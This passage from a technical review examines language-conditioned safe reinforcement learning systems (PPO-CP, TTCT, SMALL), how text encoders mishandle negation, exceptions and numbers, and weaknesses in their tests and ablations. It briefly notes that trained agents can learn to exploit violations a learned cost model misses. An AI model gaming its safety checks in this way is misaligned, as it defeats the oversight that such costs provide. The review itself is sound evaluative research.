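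Fixed templates also make the language test smaller than the number of moves suggests. The grid templates in the 2024 preprint from Wang and colleagues can produce only eight different sentences: one for a safe tile, three for standing on a hazard, three for standing next to one, and one for a nearby reward. If the descriptor in PPO-CP was similar, its cost function for 20 rules amounted to a table of 160 yes-or-no answers, which a person could fill in within an hour. The F1 score would then rest on relatively few separate judgments, each repeated many times. Any wrong answer in the table would also be repeated on every visit. If the similarity between one water rule and the description of a water tile falls just below the threshold, the agent can cross water without penalty in every episode with that rule, and training will encourage it to.

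Lou and colleagues mention that a learned captioning model could replace the templates. That would let the system work from images but bring back the grounding errors that the templates avoid, because a captioner can overlook or misidentify lava.

Wang and colleagues use the same component in their own system. They call their descriptor hand-engineered and say that a change in the observation format or the sensors could break it. When they removed it in one robot task, average violations rose from 5.8 to 9.6 and the reward fell from 11.6 to 7.9. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about four violations on either side of each average. Without the descriptor, the encoder still received a longer text description generated by another set of rules, not raw sensor data. The experiment therefore measured the value of a concise description,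 with the rest of the hand-made grounding still in place.

### Familiar rules, and a test that is still missing

Lou and colleagues don't mention holding out any rules from fine-tuning. They drew the 1,280 pairs at random from condensed rules, and each environment had 20 rules. If the pairs came from those same 20, each rule appeared in about 128 pairs, and each of the 190 possible combinations appeared between six and seven times on average. The F1 score of 93.7% would then measure performance on rules used in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues were more careful and fine-tuned their encoder on a separate set of rules.

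The result without fine-tuning, 86.6% of violations caught, is therefore a better guide to new wordings, because that encoder had never trained on any of the environment's rules. Even this figure may be optimistic, since the threshold and the GPT-3.5 prompt may have been chosen using the same 20 rules.

HazardWorld's 197 held-out sentences offer a cleaner test, but no published study appears to have run a pretrained encoder on them. A simple experiment would replace POLCO's two LSTMs with a pretrained encoder, keep the views, the mask network and the rest of the interpreter the same, and compare the predicted masks and budgets. Any improvement would then have to come from better encoding of the sentences.

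POLCO's masks were least accurate for distance rules, so those masks have the most room to improve. If a better encoder didn't help there, the errors would probably come from how the margin around each hazard is drawn.

The closest experiment came later in 2024, when Dong and colleagues used BERT in the HazardWorld grid with more than 200 rules of their own. They paired each rule with recorded trajectories and split the pairs at random, so the same sentence can appear in both the training and test sets.

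## December 2024: Learning violations from whole trajectories

PPO-CP evaluates each move by itself, so it cannot enforce "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!" Stepping on grass breaks that rule only if the agent has already touched lava. Dong and colleagues designed the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) for rules like this and presented it at NeurIPS in December 2024. After every move, TTCT compares the rule with the agent's whole history in the episode and outputs whether the agent has broken it.

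TTCT also counts violations differently. In HazardWorld, each step onto a limited hazard has a cost of 1, and the sentence sets the budget. In TTCT's environments, the episode ends as soon as the agent breaks its rule. That last step has a cost of 1 and all earlier steps have a cost of 0, so the average cost per episode is the share of episodes with a violation. The number in "Do not cross lava more than five times" helps define the violation instead of setting a budget, which is closer to what a speaker means than a limit on the average number of steps.

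### One model for four kinds of rule

The rules fall into four types. Most need some memory of the episode:

| Rule type | Example | What the model has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Please touch water less than three times. | The number of water steps |
| Sequential | After walking past lava, don't go back to the water. | Whether the agent has touched lava |
| Relational | Maintain a safe distance of 0.25 from the hazard. | The current distance |
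| Mathematical | You have 20 health points; lava takes 3, grass takes 2 and water restores 1. | A running total |

POLCO could not represent the health-point rules because its budget mask counts every forbidden step as 1. It could not penalize lava more than grass, or reduce the total penalty for water. TTCT handles all four rule types with the same network, whereas Yang and colleagues trained a separate interpreter for each type.

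To make the training data, Dong and colleagues let an agent act at random and recorded its trajectories. A hand-written program then analyzed the recordings and described them in sentences built from templates. Each training example pairs a rule with a trajectory cut off at the step where the agent first breaks that rule.

### Matching a history with a sentence

At each step, one small network encodes the agent's observation and another encodes its action. A transformer then processes the sequence of results. Transformers compute each output as a learned, weighted mixture of the items in a sequence, and this one can draw only on the current step and earlier ones. Its output at step t, written Hₜ, therefore summarizes the history up to that point. BERT turns the rule into a vector L of the same length, and TTCT compares the two:

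simₜ = e^α · cos(Hₜ, L)

The learned number α stretches the cosine similarity over a wider range. A high score means the history breaks the rule. In a sample of ten pairs, the scores for matching histories and rules were between 7.6 and 9.5, and all other scores were within 0.8 of zero. TTCT reports a violation when the score reaches a threshold β, which Dong and colleagues set at 7.09.

Two losses train the encoders. The first is contrastive, like the loss in PPO-CP, but it compares rules with trajectories instead of with other rules. Training uses batches of 194 pairs. For each trajectory τ, the scores against all the rules in the batch become probabilities:

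pᵢ = exp(sim(τ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(τ, yⱼ))

The loss has two parts. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and a target that gives higher probability to the rules broken in the trajectory. The second is the same calculation from each rule to all the trajectories, and the loss is the average of the two. More than one rule can be correct for a trajectory. For example, an agent that goes from water to lava breaks both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava."

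To learn grounding, TTCT's trajectory encoder must learn which codes in the agent's view separate histories that break lava rules from histories that break water rules. It does this without the marked lava cells that POLCO's training required, or the hand-written descriptor that the system by Lou and colleagues used to turn each observation into words.

Hand-written code still does some of this work, because the program that labels the trajectories has to recognize lava, count visits and check the order of events. But this program runs only while the training data is being made, and people watching recordings could in principle replace it. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) trained a safety model without any written rules, using labels that mark a whole trajectory as accepted or rejected, and they included a small study with human feedback.

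### Lava first, then grass

The contrastive loss uses only the end of each trajectory. An encoder could therefore do well on it and still match the lava-then-grass rule too early, as soon as the agent touched lava. A second loss, the within-trajectory loss, compares the steps of one trajectory with each other:

pₜ = exp(simₜ) / Σₖ exp(simₖ)

L_WT = −(1/T) [ Σ log(1 − pₜ) + log p_T ]

The sum covers every step before the last one, T, where the violation occurs. The loss is small when the last step has nearly all the probability. In this shortened episode, the scores and costs are invented:

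| Step | Cell | Rule broken? | Score | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | No | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Floor | No | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Lava | No | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Floor | No | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Floor beside grass | No | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| 6 | Grass | Yes | 8.2 | 1 |

The agent stands on grass at steps 1 and 6, and only the history distinguishes them. With these scores, the within-trajectory loss is 0.004. If the score had jumped to 8.2 at the lava and stayed there, the four steps from 3 to 6 would share the probability equally and the loss would be 0.37. Training therefore favors an encoder that keeps the score low until the agent reaches grass after the lava.

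Dong and colleagues show a longer episode with the same rule and pattern. The agent first crosses grass, which TTCT correctly allows, then touches lava, and later returns to grass, where the score passes the threshold. TTCT assigns a fairly large cost to the lava steps and small, rising costs to some floor steps on the way back.

### Charging for steps that break nothing

These earlier costs come from a separate part of TTCT, the cost assignment component. It addresses the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning. If the agent is penalized only at the grass, it has to work out from many failed episodes that the lava several moves earlier was part of the reason.

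The component first weights the history by its score, so that steps closer to a violation count for more, and then computes a cost from the weighted history and the rule:

eₜ = sigmoid(simₜ)

ĉₜ = sigmoid( F( eₜHₜ, L ) )

F is a small trainable layer, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A second layer predicts a total, Ĉ, from the rule alone. Training then makes the step costs add up to that total:

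L_CA = ( Σ ĉₜ − Ĉ )²

The sum again leaves out the last step. If the history breaks the rule, TTCT ignores ĉₜ and outputs a cost of 1.

This loss is a weak guide to which steps are dangerous. The model predicts both the step costs and the total, so the loss would be just as low if all of these predictions were close to zero. It would also be low if the model spread the total evenly over lava and floor. The sensible pattern in the example must come mostly from what the encoders have already learned, since the cost layers receive their output. Dong and colleagues show this pattern in three episodes, one each for a quantitative, a sequential and a mathematical rule, but they do not measure how often it appears.

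The step costs also change the problem the agent solves. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) proves that spreading a late cost over earlier steps leaves the best policy unchanged if the new costs add up to the original cost in every trajectory. Its model predicts the final cost after each step, and the change in that prediction becomes the step's cost. If touching lava raises the prediction from 0.05 to 0.45, that step costs 0.40. If the agent then stays off the grass, later steps have negative costs that cancel the 0.40.

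TTCT cannot cancel a penalty in this way, because a sigmoid output is always positive. In the invented episode, the penalties for the first five steps total 0.44, and they would remain even if the agent turned away from the grass and finished without a violation. Training therefore discourages the agent from touching lava at all, although the rule permits it to touch lava if it then avoids grass. This may well make the agent safer, but it follows a stricter rule than the one it was given.

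Low and colleagues tie their step values to the labels more directly. Their model assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors has to predict whether a person or program would accept the trajectory. They still describe the values as surrogates for the hidden cost rather than recovered values of it. Gelo and colleagues add that methods like their own find statistical associations and so identify risky situations, which may differ from the actions that cause the harm.

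The agent also needs a memory, since it cannot decide whether to step on grass without knowing whether it has touched lava. TTCT's policy network therefore receives the encoded history, the encoded rule and the current observation. The policy network uses its own copies of the encoders, which continue to train with the policy, while the copies that predict the cost stay frozen. Without this separation, training could lower the predicted cost by changing the encoders instead of the agent's behavior.

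### One alarm in five is false

In the violation detection test, TTCT reached 0.98 for AUC, accuracy and recall, and 0.81 for precision. For every 1,000 real violations, it caught about 982, missed about 18 and raised about 234 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in five was wrong.

Accuracy was high despite this many false alarms because violations were rare in the test. The four figures together imply that only about 8% of the pairs were violations, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92% of the time.

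False alarms can harm training, even if missing few violations is a sensible priority for a safety system. Each false alarm adds a cost of 1, as much as a real violation, and teaches the agent to avoid something that the rule allows. The published precision does not measure how often this happens during training, because the test scored each trajectory once, at its end, whereas TTCT checks the agent after every move. If each move had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 63% of episodes with 200 moves would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in particular histories, which would lower that share, but agents could still learn to avoid those histories.

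Dong and colleagues also pool all rule types in the detection score. Counting lava steps, remembering one event and adding up health points differ considerably in difficulty, so the average could be good even if the result on arithmetic were weak.

### How a learned cost beat the true one

The main experiment compared agents trained on TTCT's predicted cost with agents trained on the ground-truth cost. It used the HazardWorld grid and a simulated robot that drives to a goal among vases and other hazards. Each comparison used three algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian; CPPO-PID, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier more smoothly; and FOCOPS, which first finds the best permitted policy in theory, then fits the network to it. Each cell gives the average reward, then the violation rate.

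| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71 / 0.61 | 2.70 / 0.28 | 2.57 / 0.56 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.00 / 0.40 | 2.01 / 0.28 | 2.00 / 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53 / 0.58 | 1.52 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.43 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.19 | −0.62 / 0.35 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.11 | −0.08 / 0.29 |
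| Robot, FOCOPS | −0.63 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 0.10 | −0.63 / 0.23 |

Agents trained with TTCT had a lower violation rate than agents trained with the true cost in all six comparisons, with about the same reward in five and more in the sixth. The difference was clearest for PPO-Lagrangian in the grid, where 28% of episodes had violations with TTCT, compared with 61% with the true cost. The difference for FOCOPS in the grid was smaller than the variation between runs.

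TTCT's predictions include false alarms, but they can still train an agent better than the true cost does, mostly because of the step costs. Without step costs (last column), TTCT did about as well as the true cost on average, as expected from a fairly accurate copy of it. The step costs gave the agent earlier feedback, with a warning at the lava instead of a single penalty at the grass.

The true-cost agents were also weak baselines, especially in the robot task. Plain PPO, which ignores the rules, broke them in 32% of robot episodes, and two of the three algorithms with the true cost broke them more often. For limits on visits, Dong and colleagues chose the late penalty when they set up the task, whereas POLCO's agent gets feedback from the first lava step. A fairer comparison would have given the true-cost agents earlier feedback too, for example by redistributing the true cost as Gelo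 and colleagues do.

Even the best grid agents broke their rule in 28% of episodes. Misread sentences are unlikely to explain most of these failures, because agents given the true cost, which detects every violation, failed more often. Learning to act on the rule seems to have been harder than recognizing a violation. The 98% recall may also not hold during training, because it was measured on random trajectories and, as with POLCO, agents can learn to exploit violations the cost model misses.

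### What was new at test time

The tests of TTCT support a narrower claim than Dong and colleagues make when they describe it as a general method for free-form language. The sentences come from templates, and the random 80/20 split divides pairs of trajectories and rules, so the same rule can appear in both the training and test sets. If a rule appears in ten pairs, the chance that all ten end up in the test set is about one in ten million. Two rules seem to appear twice in the ten sample pairs that the paper shows. Nearly every test sentence must therefore have occurred in training, so the AUC of 0.98 measures how well TTCT judges new trajectories under familiar sentences. The agents also trained with rules drawn from a fixed pool.

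The experiments did not test new rule types either, since all four types were in the training data. They show that one network can learn several types together, which is an improvement over POLCO, but not that it can handle a new one. TTCT could accept a rule of a new type, such as "Never step on lava twice in a row", without any new component, and its transformer receives the history that the rule requires. It is unknown whether BERT's vector for that sentence would be close to the vectors for the right trajectories.

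A modest test would have withheld every rule that forbids grass after lava but kept rules about grass after water and water after lava. Passing it would have shown that TTCT can recombine known events in a known logical form. A harder test would have withheld all the health-point rules. Dong and colleagues took their training method from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and hoped TTCT would transfer as flexibly. But TTCT learned from little more than 200 rules, whereas CLIP learned from an enormous variety of captions.

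### LavaWall again, with a retrained policy

Dong and colleagues tested transfer more directly in LavaWall, the gridworld that Yang and colleagues had used in 2020. A wall of lava with a single opening divides the map, and the agent has to reach the reward on the other side. Dong and colleagues reused the cost model from HazardWorld without further training, but trained the policy in LavaWall using the predicted costs.

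The violation rate in LavaWall ended up low and comparable to that of a policy trained there on the true cost. This is decent evidence that the trajectory encoder recognizes lava in a new arrangement. It doesn't show whether the encoder recognizes new hazards, because HazardWorld already contains lava, although Dong and colleagues describe LavaWall's hazards as different. It also doesn't show whether an agent could obey the rule in a new map without training there first. POLCO exceeded its limits in LavaWall, but its policy was tested there without training, which is harder, so the two results cannot be compared.

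In HazardWorld, TTCT's agents were clearly safer than those with the true cost, but in LavaWall they were only about as safe. The step costs may have transferred less well than the detection of violations, or early warnings may help less when the only obstacle is a single wall with one opening. A detection score for LavaWall and a run without the step costs would have helped to decide between these explanations.

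### A smaller text encoder and longer episodes

Dong and colleagues also replaced BERT (110 million parameters) with GPT-2 (137 million), a text-generating model, and with a transformer of 25 million parameters. They plotted reward and violations during training in the grid for all three, but gave no final figures and did not conclude which encoder is best.

The comparison could not have shown much about pretraining in any case, because the same 200 or so sentences appear in training and testing. An encoder only has to tell them apart and link each one to the right trajectories. A small network can learn that from enough examples because, unlike the LSTM that Lou and colleagues tested, it is trained directly on matching sentences to trajectories. Rewriting the test rules with synonyms would have shown what BERT's pretraining adds.

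In tests with the same set of rules and trajectories of 50 to 400 steps, the trajectory encoder's AUC first rose with length and then fell slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the transformer's difficulty in capturing information from the whole sequence. This is a grounding error in time, because the sentence and the lava look the same as before but the relevant event lies further back.

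Formal logic avoids this problem. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and use automata to detect violations and turn them into costs. The rule about lava and grass becomes

G( lava → G ¬grass )

where G means "at every step from now on." An automaton needs to remember only whether the agent has touched lava, and it remembers this equally well after 10 steps or 10,000. In exchange, someone has to translate the sentence into the formula and write the code that recognizes lava and grass, which are the two jobs that TTCT learns from examples.

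## 2025–2026: Negation, exceptions and a separate check for violations

The formula for the lava-and-grass rule applies negation to exactly one symbol, whereas a sentence vector combines "never" with the other words in the rule. "You may walk on lava" and "Never walk on lava" have opposite meanings but share most of their content, and a report that the agent is standing near lava has much in common with both. Cosine similarity mainly measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so it can be high even when the report doesn't describe a violation. This is a weakness of PPO-CP, which assigns a cost whenever the similarity between rule and report exceeds a fixed threshold.

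### A permission, an exception and a number

Three invented rules show how the comparison can go wrong:

| Rule | Report | Violation? | Shared content |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may walk on lava. | The agent is on lava. | No | lava |
| Don't step on lava unless you have the key. | The agent is on lava and has the key. | No | lava, having the key |
| Don't step on lava unless you have the key. | The agent is on lava and has nothing. | Yes | lava |
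| Don't step on lava more than twice. | The agent has stepped on lava twice. | No | stepping, lava, twice |
| Don't step on lava more than twice. | The agent has stepped on lava three times. | Yes | stepping, lava |

Nothing an agent does can violate a permission, so the correct cost for the first rule is always zero, but a similarity score would still be high whenever the agent stood on lava. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether language models can pick out the cases that might break a rule, leaves permissions out of its dataset because no case can break them.

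The exception and the number are harder, because the report of permitted behavior has more in common with the rule than the report of the violation does. If its similarity is also higher, any threshold low enough to catch the violation would also penalize the permitted step.

PPO-CP condenses the rule first, which can remove a misleading permission. But shortening a rule that includes "unless you have the key" to a plain prohibition changes the rule.

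### Encoders that overlook "not"

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) measured how encoders treat negation, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white." Among the pairs rated least similar, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner 99% of the time. That is reasonable for a measure of topic, since a sentence and its negation are about the same thing.

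The comparison with near-paraphrases is more troubling. Eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. Two older encoders from Reimers and Gurevych's family, which includes PPO-CP's encoder, did so 71% and 74% of the time. On a harder test that combined negation with antonyms and offered three candidate paraphrases, the older two scored 31% and 35%, about the same as guessing, while the recent eight averaged 59%.

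Further training can help. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one of those older encoders, MPNet, on 248,000 triples generated with GPT-3.5. Each triple contained a sentence, a negated version and a hedged version, such as "I will probably go to school". Training moved the sentence's representation closer to that of the hedged version and further from that of the negated one.

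| Test | Chance | MPNet | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two queries that differ in a negation | 25% | 8.1% | 40.6% |
| Queries with an exclusion, such as "apart from" | 50% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary document retrieval | – | 43.1 | 35.8 |

In the first test, the encoder has to rank two documents correctly for both queries. If it ignores the negation, it ranks them the same way twice and fails, which is why MPNet scored below chance. The second test is the closest of these to a rule with an exception, and fine-tuning helped much less there. Fine-tuning also made ordinary retrieval worse, because the encoder lost some of its sensitivity to topic.

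PPO-CP might not benefit from such an encoder. When the agent violates "Don't step on lava," the report is the affirmative sentence "The agent is on lava." PPO-CP detects the violation only if the rule and the report have similar embeddings, so it partly depends on the encoder giving little weight to "don't." An encoder more sensitive to negation might instead match the rule with "The agent is not on lava," which describes obedience. Fine-tuning for negation could therefore improve how PPO-CP handles permissions but make it miss violations of prohibitions, unless the training also covered what counts as a violation, as TTCT's does.

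### Applying the logic outside the encoder

Image models make the same mistake, and studies of them explain it better. CLIP, whose training method TTCT borrowed, also turns two inputs into vectors and compares them. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which CLIP had to pick the correct caption for an image from four options. On one image collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption stated what was in the image, but only 3% when it stated what was missing. Larger versions of CLIP did no better overall.

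Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on about 70 million synthetic captions, many of them negated. This raised its accuracy on a second collection from 39% to 54%, where guessing gives 25%. The gain did not carry over to a more direct test in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For a query such as "no dog," an image without a dog should score higher than an image with one. The original CLIP scored the pair correctly in 11% of comparisons, and the fine-tuned version did so in 13%. Four other versions fine-tuned for negation or word order were correct in between 9% and 19% of comparisons.

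Alshehri and colleagues found that "not" shifts CLIP's text vectors in a fairly consistent direction, but that the shift is too small to change which images score highest. A query about two objects scores roughly the average of the separate scores for each, whatever words connect them. Text encoders may also represent negation but give it too little weight. When Cao gave more weight to the vector components that best distinguished paraphrases from negations, the average score of the recent encoders on the antonym test rose from 59% to 74%. This took only 200 training examples and no change to the encoders.

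Alshehri and colleagues leave the encoder alone and apply the logic separately. A language model splits the query into objects and marks which ones should be absent. CLIP scores each object, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest. If p is the score for an object's presence, the score for its absence is 1 − p. For "A but not B," the program takes the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low:

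score = 2 / ( 1/p_A + 1/(1 − p_B) )

The same arithmetic would suit the rule about lava and the key, which the agent breaks by being on lava without the key. With invented scores, the two situations compare like this:

| Situation | Lava | Key | Average | Lava but no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On lava with the key (allowed) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| On lava without the key (violation) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

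The average ranks the allowed situation higher, while the harmonic mean ranks it lower. The full method, which uses the result to correct CLIP's usual similarity score, raised accuracy on a benchmark of such queries from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best fine-tuned model. For "A but not B" queries alone, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 82.8%.

This is good evidence that the trouble with negation comes more from the comparison than from the encoder. It also makes reading errors harder to separate from grounding errors. An encoder can register the "not" and recognize the lava, but the system can still return the wrong cost because a single similarity score can't combine them. More pretraining on text would not necessarily fix that.

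### Numbers almost disappear

Encoders handle numbers even worse. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that were identical except for the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An encoder succeeded if it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Accuracy averaged 54% across all number formats, while guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and smaller ones 51%.

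Single-digit numbers, which HazardWorld uses in its limits, were among the easier formats, but the encoders averaged only 56% on them. The best encoder, with eight billion parameters, reached 62.5%. MiniLM, a small encoder from the Sentence-BERT family, scored 50.2%.

The other words in a sentence seem to obscure the number. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, changing only the size of the holding, and found that neighboring versions had similarities close to 1. Most encoders did better when the questions were shortened to something like "Which number is above 200?"

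The vector may still contain the number. Deng and colleagues tried to recover it with a linear regression, but their measure of fit, adjusted R², was above 1 for every encoder. A meaningful value can't exceed 1, so the test doesn't show whether the number is there. POLCO's threshold network learned to extract limits from sentences, with a typical error of about half a step, because it trained on the correct numbers. For a rule with a budget, a network that outputs the number is therefore a much safer choice than a similarity score.

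### Language models that answer in words

A large language model can take the rule and the report together and answer whether the agent has broken the rule. It can relate "unless" to the key and "twice" to a count, instead of compressing each text separately and comparing the results. Some models do this much better than others.

By September 2026, the strongest models handled even difficult negation consistently. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models 120 puzzles in which statements depended on one another's negations, without specifying how to interpret "not." Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave a definite answer when the alternatives agreed on one, and otherwise said the answer could not be determined. The open models' answers varied and did not follow any single interpretation.

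Less capable models did worse in other studies. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that all the models it tested were much less accurate on negated prompts, although their internal activity responded to the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

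*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 negated questions about images. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose. A small model that answers yes-or-no questions fluently may therefore still misjudge rules that contain "not".

### SMALL multiplies a verdict by a similarity

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published SMALL (Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with natural Language constraints) in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI. The system is designed for teams of agents. It keeps most of PPO-CP's design but also uses a language model to check whether each agent has broken the rule.

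As in PPO-CP, a large language model first condenses the rule, and a BERT-based encoder then turns the result into a vector. Here, the language model's prompt also includes a few worked examples.

Fine-tuning the encoder uses triplets of rules instead of pairs. The first two rules in a triplet forbid the same thing and the third is about something else. With d as a cosine-based distance and α as a margin, the loss for one triplet is

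L = max( 0, α + d(rule 1, rule 2) − d(rule 1, rule 3) )

In an example from Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the first two rules are about avoiding blue circles and the third is a warning about collisions. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the two circle rules are 0.3 apart, and the collision rule is 0.4 from the first circle rule. The loss is then 0.1. It reaches zero once the collision rule is at least 0.2 farther from the first circle rule than the second circle rule is.

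This training teaches the encoder to separate topics, not to separate a prohibition from a permission. If "Feel free to cross the blue circles" never appears as a third rule, nothing pushes it away from "Avoid the blue circles." SMALL therefore leaves that distinction to the second language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. At every move, the model receives the rule and a text description of what one agent observes. Its answer, v, is 1 if the agent has violated the rule and 0 if not. The predicted cost is

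ĉ = v · max(0, s)

where s is a score that rises with the similarity between the condensed rule and the description. For a rule that permits lava and forbids water, the calculation could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Description | Similarity score | Correct verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On lava | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Next to water | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| On water | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The verdict removes the false alarms that similarity alone would raise in the first two rows, but it also lets the model cancel a cost entirely. If the model fails to detect the violation in the third row, the agent incurs no cost for crossing the water, however similar the rule and the description are.

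Multiplying by the similarity also makes the penalty depend on the rule's wording. If an unusual phrasing lowered the score on water from 0.8 to 0.4, it would halve the penalty for the same violation. An agent with a cost budget of 2 could then commit five violations instead of two. Using the verdict alone as the cost would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing that version.

SMALL's verdict and the separate logic of Alshehri and colleagues address the same weakness. In the image method, the "not" has a fixed effect once the language model has parsed the query. In SMALL, the small model must work out that effect again at every move, up to 2,000 times per episode for two robots in one task. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of these verdicts, so it's unclear how often the model gets a negation or an exception wrong. Like PPO-CP, SMALL can't enforce rules about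 counts or order unless the description includes a history.

### Grids, robots and a highway

Wang and colleagues also built LaMaSafe, a benchmark with three environments:

| Environment | Agents | Task | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two | Reach their own balls within 300 moves | Avoid a type of terrain and each other |
| Goal | Teams of wheeled or legged robots | Reach a series of targets in 1,000 moves | Avoid obstacles and each other |
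| Highway | Five cars among five others | Drive fast without crashing for 50 moves | Follow one of four UK Highway Code rules |

As in PPO-CP, the grid has a scattered layout and a lava-filled one. Goal has three difficulty levels, each with more obstacles than the last. On the highway, each violation adds 1 to the cost and each collision adds 5.

In all three environments, agents trained with SMALL committed far fewer violations than agents trained with the same learning algorithms but no penalty for breaking the rule. The other agents received only the rule's vector as a guide to the rule, so this difference was to be expected. The SMALL agents' rewards were similar in the grid and in Goal, and sometimes 10–15% lower on the highway. The 2024 preprint includes a more informative comparison, with agents trained on the true cost. In a hard version of Goal with four legged robots, agents trained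 with SMALL did about as well as those agents or slightly worse.

Rule 264, which also applies on the highway, is the only one of these rules with a clear exception. It requires drivers to keep left unless they are overtaking. Violations fell especially sharply, but this doesn't show whether the verdict handled the exception correctly, because a car that stayed in the left lane and never overtook would also have obeyed the rule.

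### What removing each part shows

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL's parts in the easiest version of Goal, with two Ant robots, each with four jointed legs. The cost is the number of violations. Each figure is averaged over three training runs with different random seeds and is followed by the spread.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full SMALL | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| No verdict | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
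| No language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| No descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| No fine-tuning | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| Random vector for the rule | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| No cost at all | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |

Without the verdict, similarity is the only source of cost. Agents then earned less than half as much reward, while the number of violations hardly changed, which suggests that the verdict improves reward but not safety. Similarity alone may cause false alarms near hazards, making agents too cautious to move freely.

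The version without a language model is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that it relies only on the encoder, which also seems to describe the version without a verdict, yet agents were bold without the language model and timid without the verdict. The difference is probably that the version without a language model also doesn't condense the rules. In the preprint, a single language model both condenses the rules and gives the verdicts, so removing it would remove both steps. If that happened here, encoding the original rules produced a cost too weak to restrain the agents. Violations similarly rose when Lou and colleagues stopped condensing.

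Removing fine-tuning tests whether the encoder needs training on rules. It lowered the reward and raised the average number of violations, as removing the descriptor did.

Replacing the rule's vector with random numbers tests whether the vector needs to be meaningful. Two unrelated vectors with hundreds of components usually have a similarity close to zero, so the predicted cost would almost vanish, which would explain why violations soared. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher reward to extra exploration, but agents facing almost no penalty could earn more for that reason alone. The test confirms that SMALL needs a meaningful vector, but it doesn't show that SMALL understands negation, because an encoder that recognized only the words "blue circles" would also pass. Using the vector of an opposite rule, such as "Drive through the blue circles," would have been a better test.

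Three runs can support only the largest differences. If the spreads are standard deviations, reward drops by more than four standard errors without the verdict. Violations rise by only about one and a half standard errors without a language model, which could easily be chance. The same is true of the increases without the descriptor and without fine-tuning.

It is also unclear which model gave the verdicts behind these figures. The component results match those in the preprint after rounding, but the preprint names Llama3-8B as the judge, a model about 13 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. The published formula defines the reward as the negative of the distance to the target, so it can never exceed zero, yet every reward in the table is positive.

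### 169 sentences with two meanings

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on separate rules, but they don't mention holding out others to test the agents. They write in the preprint that SMALL can understand descriptions it has never encountered. That may be true of the encoder when agent training begins, but the agents were apparently trained and scored on the same sentences.

The collection, which the preprint lists for the grid and for Goal, contains very few different rules. All 83 grid sentences permit lava and grass, forbid water and warn about collisions. All 86 Goal sentences require the robots to avoid blue circles and each other. An agent could therefore ignore the sentences and still obey every rule by always avoiding collisions, as well as water in the grid and blue circles in Goal.

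The grid layout full of lava has a single safe path, which matters only under a rule against lava. No sentence on the list forbids lava, so if the published experiments used the same sentences, the layout did not test what it was built to test.

Tests on the grid sentences would have shown most directly whether the verdict fixes the problem, since each sentence combines two permissions with a prohibition. But the published component tests all took place in Goal, where the rules contain no permissions.

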